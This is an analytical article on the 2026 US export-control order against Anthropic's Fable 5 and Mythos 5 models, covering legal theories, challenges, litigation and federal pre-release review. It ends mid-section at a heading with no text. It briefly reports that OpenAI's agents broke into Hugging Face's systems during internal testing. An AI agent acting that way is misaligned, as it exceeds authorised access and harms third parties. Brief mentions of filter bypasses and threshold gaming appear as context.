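The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan describe. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. News reports suggested this was SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

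Retaliation alone doesn't explain the order well. The first warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the government withdrew the controls within three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. The feud may still have made officials less willing to give Anthropic more time or to believe its explanation. Warner had passed on the NSA director's alarming account, but he also questioned the order. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he said the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised serious questions about whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the order.

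### The cost to defenders and customers

Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those outside the approved list waited longer. William Wright, who runs the firm Closed Door Security, told Poireault that such an abrupt cut-off would cause huge logistical problems for critical industries that used the model. Attackers lost much less if they could turn to other models, as the open letter argued. Anthropic's remaining models still worked, so most customers could use a weaker one.

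When Fable 5 came back online, its new filter sent more harmless programming requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 than before. Moussouris complained in July of "trigger-happy guardrails" that held back defenders while their adversaries kept working. Other companies also had to consider whether they could face a similar order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

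The order came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would have to consider the risk of the government turning Anthropic's models off again. That risk gave the company a strong reason to accept Lutnick's conditions, whether or not it thought them fair.

The order cut off allied governments along with America's adversaries. Those allies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order undermined the government's own programme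 to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back.

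## Whether remote use of a model is an export, and how a restriction can be challenged

Anthropic got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back online by negotiating, so no court decided whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was entitled to restrict them. His licence requirement covered foreign users of Fable 5 only if something in their exchange with the model was an export. Those users received answers to their questions but never a copy of the model, and the Commerce Department had been telling companies since 2009 that running software for customers over the internet was generally not an export.

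### The two authorities behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of dual-use goods and technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through regulations. Lutnick cited one provision of the Act and one of the regulations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

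The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A powerful new AI model could plausibly qualify. But the Act sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). It is hard to see how he could have completed it for models that Anthropic had released only three days earlier.

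The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain them. Mayer Brown thought that public reports of what the models could do gave this worry a factual basis. However, Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, meaning foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The firm knew of no precedent for using the provision that way. The government could reply that a block on a few countries would be easy to evade, since users can disguise where they are.

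Lutnick's "is informed" letter took effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department did not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials have fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

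This procedure suits a shipment of chips. The seller knows who the buyer is, the goods may leave within days, and a public warning could alert the buyer. Anthropic had a vast number of users whose nationality it did not know, so the same kind of letter had a much larger effect.

### The weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. The law treats them differently. Under the Act, "technology" includes information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, whether or not it is in physical form. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary".

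Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has copied the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of certain unpublished models on the control list. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it. Lutnick did not strictly need a list entry, since section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations.

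But a control on the weights would have made no difference to ordinary users, who never receive them. It would have applied to any foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The theory would justify forbidding Anthropic to send a copy of Fable 5 to Paris, but not the shutdown.

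### The answers

The provider clearly releases the model's answers, since they reach the user. If a model writes a working attack program for a customer abroad, that program might be information necessary to develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers such answers.

Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He named the models but no kind of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items the answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a control on answers would have covered answers that did not yet exist. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it.

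Most answers, such as a translated recipe or a draft contract, also do not help anyone attack a computer. To justify blocking all answers to stop the few that do, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them, which the two sides disputed in June. This theory could support a narrower order that required a licence only for specified kinds of attack code. Anthropic could comply by adjusting its filters, without checking users' nationality.

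### Use of the running model

Only the broadest theory supports the order as Anthropic understood it. According to IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, Lutnick described the restricted act as "sending or taking" the model out of the country by any means. Read literally, that might not cover a user who only sends questions. But his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted listed organisations from needing an export licence for Mythos 5. Those organisations were getting online access, not a copy of the weights, so he evidently considered online access an export. Anthropic could hardly have tested the narrower reading by leaving the models on, because it would have risked criminal penalties.

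The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered similar questions in three advisory opinions. On 13 January 2009 it answered a company that asked about renting out computing power (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It concluded that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. If a customer exported data produced with the service, the provider was not the exporter.

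In the second opinion, in January 2011, the bureau decided that the work of foreign employees who maintained a cloud provider's computers did not amount to a deemed export of the customers' data. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that the provider could still need a licence if those employees had access to other controlled software or technology. Anthropic could likewise need a licence if its foreign researchers handle model weights.

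The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a served AI model, because the provider supplied the software as well as the computers. Officials concluded that the provider exported no software when customers used a program online without downloading it. Certain foreign governments could even use restricted encryption software on an American server without a licence. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view, in which software is exported only when a copy crosses the border. Philip Karn's disk would have counted as an export under that view, but a website that encrypted messages for foreigners would not.

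The opinions do not settle whether remote use of an AI model is an export. In 2014 the bureau said there "may be export of technology" when someone uses software remotely, which leaves room for the argument about a model's answers. The 2009 opinion concerned a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can read the logs. Each opinion also depended on the facts the company described. Even so, cloud companies have built their compliance procedures on the bureau's view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Lutnick was free to argue that AI models are different, but he did not explain why in his letter.

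Even in 2009, some cloud services still needed a licence. A separate rule, section 744.6, required Americans to get one before providing any service that they knew would directly assist certain foreign missile programmes or anyone's chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability that the service would do so counted as knowing. Such a rule can cover an online service without calling it an export. But it depends on what the provider knows about a customer's purpose, so it would not have justified cutting off every customer.

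### Distillation and object code

The government's best argument that use amounts to release may rest on distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the original's abilities without the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this, which would make it awkward for the company to argue in court that its models' answers reveal nothing important about them.

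The Harvard essay answers by comparing access to a model with the release of object code, the compiled form of a program, which people can barely read. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The regulations nonetheless expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule, which covers only the release of source code or technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make the release of object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export either.

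That argument is persuasive for a French engineer in Ohio. It is weaker for a user in France, who has to rely on the 2014 opinion instead, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports and sending a copy of object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation also takes far more queries than most customers send, so limiting volume or banning accounts that show signs of copying would address it more precisely than banning foreigners.

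### The exception for published material

The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The same principle eventually exempted published encryption code from licensing.

But the argument is in tension with Anthropic's other defence. If giving people access to Fable 5 does not release the model, it is hard to argue that giving the public access publishes it. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and charges for answers, unlike an author who posts source code for anyone to copy. Mythos 5 was not available to the public, so the exception would not cover it. The exception might apply more easily to an answer that only repeats published information about a known software flaw.

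The government could instead use Treasury's sanctions rules. These already restrict some cloud services to Russia, so American law can cover a service when officials use a suitable statute. Lutnick did not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorises most sanctions but forbids controls on "informational materials".

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act before the order. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rented advanced American chips through the cloud because they could not buy them.

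The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let officials control a foreign person's access to an item over a network from another location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department can already inform individual companies that they need a licence for exports, and the bill would extend this power to remote access.

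IAPS thinks the House text is broad enough to cover AI models served online. The Senate version, which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is much narrower. It covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only when the user is a person or organisation linked to one of a few countries, including China and Russia. It would apply to a Chinese company that rented chips to train its own model, but not to one that queried Fable 5.

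Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no reason to pass it. The Senate sponsors said more cautiously that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and judges usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law when interpreting an older statute. Still, the bill shows that many in Congress doubted the power only five months before Lutnick used it.

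The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in the summer of 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would require the department to keep certain congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but it would add no hearing or appeal for companies that want to contest an order.

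### Routes of challenge

In principle, a company that receives an "is informed" letter can object in several ways. The table shows who would decide each objection and the obstacles to it.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | Commerce, normally with the State, Defense and Energy departments | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President | No published criteria for licensing a served model |
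| Appeal under part 756 of the regulations | The Under Secretary who runs the export bureau | 45 days to file, then a decision within a "reasonable time" | The order stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it |
| Sue because the decision was arbitrary or poorly explained | A federal judge | No fixed date for a ruling | The 2018 Act exempts export controls from this kind of review |
| Sue because the order went beyond the Act | A federal judge | No fixed date for a ruling | Judges usually require a clear excess of power |
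| Sue under the Constitution | A federal judge | No fixed date for a ruling | The challenger must show that the order infringed a constitutional right |

A company that applies for a licence accepts that it needs one. Lutnick required "individually validated" licences, which suit a known customer buying known goods, so an application covering millions of anonymous users would have been unusual. Even the House members who wrote to Lutnick had to ask what criteria he would apply. Officials could have taken 90 days to process an application, and the order ended after 18.

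The administrative appeal would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary. To grant it, he would have had to overrule a letter signed by his superior, Lutnick. The appeal could have made the department put its reasons in writing, which would have been useful to Anthropic, but it was unlikely to produce a different answer. A customer such as a law firm in Toronto might also have had to argue that the order affected it directly enough for it to appeal.

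In most fields, a company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of title 50, part of the 2018 Act, exempts export control functions from that law's main requirements, including its rules on court review. Karn faced a similar bar in the munitions statute. That bar might no longer have applied once encryption moved to the Commerce rules, but section 4821 now covers those rules.

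That leaves two kinds of lawsuit. A challenger can argue that Lutnick did something the Act does not authorise, such as treating remote access as an export. Courts hear such claims even where a statute rules out ordinary review, but they require a plain violation, so the government may win if its reading of "release" is arguable. A challenger can also rely on the Constitution, as Karn did with a First Amendment claim that Judge Charles Richey agreed to consider.

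Anthropic took neither route. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. Cooperation was fast in this case, but Anthropic had to accept conditions on future models, and no judge had examined those conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter ending the controls set no criteria for bringing them back and included no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

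### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction that would suspend it in the meantime.

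MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim under the Export Control Reform Act looks the strongest, because it raises the question of whether access is an export. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act has to overcome the exemption in section 4821. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, but the protection for such materials limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Lutnick had not cited.

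Legion was in some ways a better plaintiff than Anthropic because it was American, had lost a service it was paying for, and was not negotiating with the government about other models. But it had no access to the evidence against Fable 5 and no part in the talks. Anthropic did not join the suit. When reporters asked for comment, it referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

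Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but also gave the government an argument for dismissal. Little has been reported about the case since, and no ruling on its main claims is publicly known.

### When the government withdraws the order

American courts decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot if the court can no longer do anything useful for the person who brought it. Defendants could abuse this rule by stopping the challenged conduct when sued and resuming it afterwards, so courts make an exception for "voluntary cessation". A defendant who stops because of a lawsuit must generally show that the conduct will not recur.

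A long dispute over printable guns shows the limits of that exception. In 2012 Defense Distributed, an organisation in Texas, posted files for 3-D printing plastic firearms. In May 2013 the State Department told the group that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission. Defense Distributed took the files down and asked the department to rule on them. It sued in May 2015, while still waiting for an answer, and the department later decided that its export rules covered some of the files. The judge refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued. The two sides settled in 2018, and the department agreed to allow the files' release.

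In a second round of litigation, control of most such files had passed to the Commerce Department by the time the court reached the claims against the State Department. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas therefore held that the claims for an injunction against the State Department were moot. He rejected the argument about voluntary cessation because the government had been working on the transfer since 2015 and had published the final rule ten months before Defense Distributed added the department to the second suit. He also presumed that government officials act in good faith. Almost ten years after the State Department's first warning, the Texas litigation had not produced a final decision on whether the department could restrict the files.

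Legion would have a better argument than Defense Distributed had. Pitman was impressed by a formal rule that had gone through several agencies and would be hard to reverse. Lutnick ended the June controls with a letter and can restore them with another, and he expressly reserved the right to do so. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the new process for reviewing models, S&P Global reported. His statement sounds more like a warning than a promise not to repeat the order.

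The government could reply that it was already negotiating with Anthropic before Legion sued, so it did not withdraw the order to escape the case. Pitman's decision does not bind a judge in Washington. Judges can also hear a dispute that ended too soon to be litigated if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. An 18-day order is certainly short enough, but Legion would find it harder to show that another order would probably affect a model it uses.

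Pitman also refused to consider files for fully automatic guns, partly because Defense Distributed had never asked the State Department whether it controlled those files. A judge might similarly tell an AI company to apply for a licence before it sues, but would have less reason to do so if the government had already named the company's models in a letter.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows what a court can do when a restriction stays in place. The company sued in March 2026 over its designation as a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled for it in late August after reading the government's internal record, which she called "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it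 would sabotage its own model, according to Huamani (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A related case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington in November. The judges there had divided, and Anthropic had asked the full court for a rehearing (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

Lin's ruling took more than five months. It concerned a different law, so it does not show that the export order was illegal, but it suggests a constitutional claim that avoids the question of whether a model is speech. Anthropic could argue retaliation if it could prove that Lutnick restricted Fable 5 to punish the company for its criticism. However, Amazon's warning gives the government an innocent explanation that the Pentagon lacked.

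### The First Amendment and served models

Without proof of retaliation, a challenger has to say whose speech the order restricted. The Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreigners living in the country have free speech rights, as do American companies such as Anthropic and Legion.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts might treat restrictions on AI before there was any such order. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The encryption cases partly support this distinction. In *Junger v. Daley*, judges protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of learned numbers for their ideas. But the same judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either,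 and researchers do learn things by studying weights. A laboratory that publishes its weights could argue more convincingly that they are protected than Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret.

The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, but not to give the model its own speech rights. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Fable 5 is still speaking to the judge. Americans also have some right to receive information, whatever its source. The government could reply that it was worried about working attack code, and that *Junger* lets it regulate what code does. But even under the lenient test in that case, the government may not restrict much more speech than its purpose requires. The June order was issued because some users might get help with hacking, but it also stopped foreign users from getting help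 with briefs, recipes and homework.

Access to the running model is the hardest of the three. Supporters of control can say that the order kept a powerful tool from certain people regardless of any message they wanted to send, while critics can reply that a printing press is also a tool, and that licensing presses was the original prior restraint. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They would call a limit on online access an "administrative prior restraint", which courts will probably allow if the procedure has enough safeguards. They think secrecy rules for AI research would have to meet the much stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system for models. Their prediction that courts would uphold restrictions therefore depends on a statute and a procedure that did not exist in June.

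### The order and the Freedman safeguards

If a court treated access to a model as protected expression, it might ask whether the order met the three safeguards that the Supreme Court required of Maryland's film censors in *Freedman*.

The first puts the burden of proof on the censor. Lutnick gave Anthropic no supporting facts in his letter and told it to apply for a licence, so Anthropic had to make the case for its own models. Sacks and other officials later gave reasons in posts and interviews, but never had to prove them to anyone outside the government.

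The second safeguard requires the censor to approve the work or go to court within a short fixed period, and to preserve the status quo until a judge rules. The order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick had no obligation to go to court. It also changed the status quo, because people were already using both models. A delay before release would have been closer to what the justices intended. The government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and could have raised its objections then, though it did not yet know about Amazon's bypass.

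The third is a prompt final decision by a judge. Anthropic would have had to sue the government itself and find a way around section 4821, while its customers looked for other models. The talks took 18 days, whereas the Baltimore film exhibitor could have expected to wait months. Few courts could have reached a final decision in 18 days, but a judge could have suspended the order within days if officials had failed to support it with evidence.

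## Federal review of models before release under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for examining powerful AI models before release. The process therefore did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the order was signed. If officials had objected to Fable 5 before its launch, no customer would have lost a service.

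### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others, but does not have to follow their advice. The NSA knows the subject well, but it also spies on other governments' communications, so it could have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

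The order describes a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Under another section, agencies should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few organisations of that kind would have qualified for Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

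The 30 days cover only the time before the partners get the model. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a wider release typically follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partner phase can last.

Section 3 states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so the disclaimer did not prevent Lutnick from using export controls later that month. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose review ran past the 30 days promised in the order could not sue under it, and neither could a company that officials rejected as a partner. Either would need to claim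 that the government had broken another law.

An earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days to review a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The final order shortened the window and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, but was otherwise much the same. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, thought that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument. Still, the shorter window matters a good deal to developers, because leading companies release new models every few weeks or months and a 90-day review could use up much of a model's lead over its competitors.

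### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not describe it. The benchmark and threshold were classified. The framework was unclassified, but the official told reporters that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

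Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

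Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the review more accurate, since a developer may change an early version a great deal. But it also means officials are likely to find any serious problem only when the company is nearly ready to launch.

During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the limit to apply to the developer's own staff. If that reading is right, the framework addresses a risk that most proposals for release rules miss, which is that a new model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems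 during internal testing. But a strict limit could slow down the engineers who have to fix the problems reviewers find.

Some in the industry worried that companies officials had not briefed would stay out of the review because they didn't know enough about it, Semafor reported. Officials told companies that they planned to promote the framework at a public event in August but would not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

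### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the text, the names of participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis for the scheme. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and that companies left out of the scheme cannot find out why.

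The agencies released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that this revealed the evaluation framework "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the office refused despite the agreement.

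The government did have to supply an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all e-mails, about the trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release. The last is a draft executive order from 24 May, with discussion of the government's legal authority.

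The government's main argument for withholding the messages about partners is that the partners' names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but not the criteria officials used to approve the partners. Its argument for withholding the framework itself is harder to follow. In August an official said the document was unclassified, but in October the government relied partly on an exemption for classified national security information. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or found that some passages refer to the classified benchmark.

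The reply also identified no statute authorising the review. The government pointed to the May draft as the record on legal authority, but withheld it as confidential advice. Cryptographers had a similar problem with the Justice Department's unpublished 1978 opinion on the export rules. No ruling on the withheld framework is publicly known.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data. OpenAI suspected this had happened with ExploitBench when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. A detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help foreign governments work out where American systems are weak.

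Even critics of the framework accept much of this. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that some technical details should stay classified, but thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to tell whether officials treat its competitors the same way, which was one of the main disputes in June.

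De Mooy points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a computer, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish a general description of the cyber abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests classified. OpenAI has already done something similar with its definition of a "Critical" model, which has only two conditions and contains nothing useful to an attacker.

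A published number would be easier to apply than a description. Earlier American proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer knows this figure in advance. But developers can keep their training just under the threshold, more efficient methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and further training can add dangerous skills at little cost. De Mooy would use such a number only to decide which models need a closer look.

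The public now has less evidence about individual models as well. In June, administration officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story described by Gizmodo. The executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its own model scored, but customers and rival companies have no assurance of seeing the results.

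None of these arguments for secrecy applies to the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing when the 30 days begin, who makes the final decision or how a developer can object.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, meaning those whose weights the developer has published. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting such models after their release.

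This seems backwards if the aim is to catch dangerous models before attackers get them. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A reviewer's mistake on an open-weight model is therefore permanent, unlike one on a served model, so a check before release would be most valuable for open-weight models.

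The exclusion has a practical explanation. Nolan reports that the open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. A review limited to American open-weight models would burden American developers without covering the Chinese models.

But without covering open-weight models, the review cannot keep an ability away from attackers for long. At most, it gives the government and its chosen partners time to repair their systems before similar abilities become freely available. Anthropic had much the same aim with Project Glasswing. That time may be short, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the flaws described in Amazon's report about Fable 5.

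Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed, and some don't know whether they could choose to submit a model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models.

### GPT-5.6

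In June, while agencies were still writing the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

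OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

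OpenAI said publicly that it did not believe "this kind of government access process" should become the long-term default, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in the preview, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It also acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have been cautious anyway, though Altman said it had been planning an open launch.

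Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days, within the 30 days set out in the order. That is quick for a government review, and OpenAI kept working towards a wider launch during that time.

It is much harder to judge whether the delay was useful, because the government has not published what it tested, what it found or why it was satisfied by 8 July. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it published the evidence behind each stage of the release, so outsiders could see that some of it was thin. With GPT-5.6, they cannot tell whether officials found a problem that OpenAI then fixed or just had no further reason to delay the release.

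### Later releases

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, referred to the US review, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The index in the Protect Democracy case lists officials' messages clearing trusted partners, dated from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September.

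Less is known about the releases from October to December. It is not public whether the NSA had designated GPT-6.2 Astra as covered before OpenAI released it in November, or how long any review took. Officials probably saw Mythos 5.2 before its release, because Anthropic had promised in the summer to give them early access. Reviews may have become quick and routine by then. They may also have led to changes that neither the government nor the companies have mentioned.

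### Voluntary review or licensing

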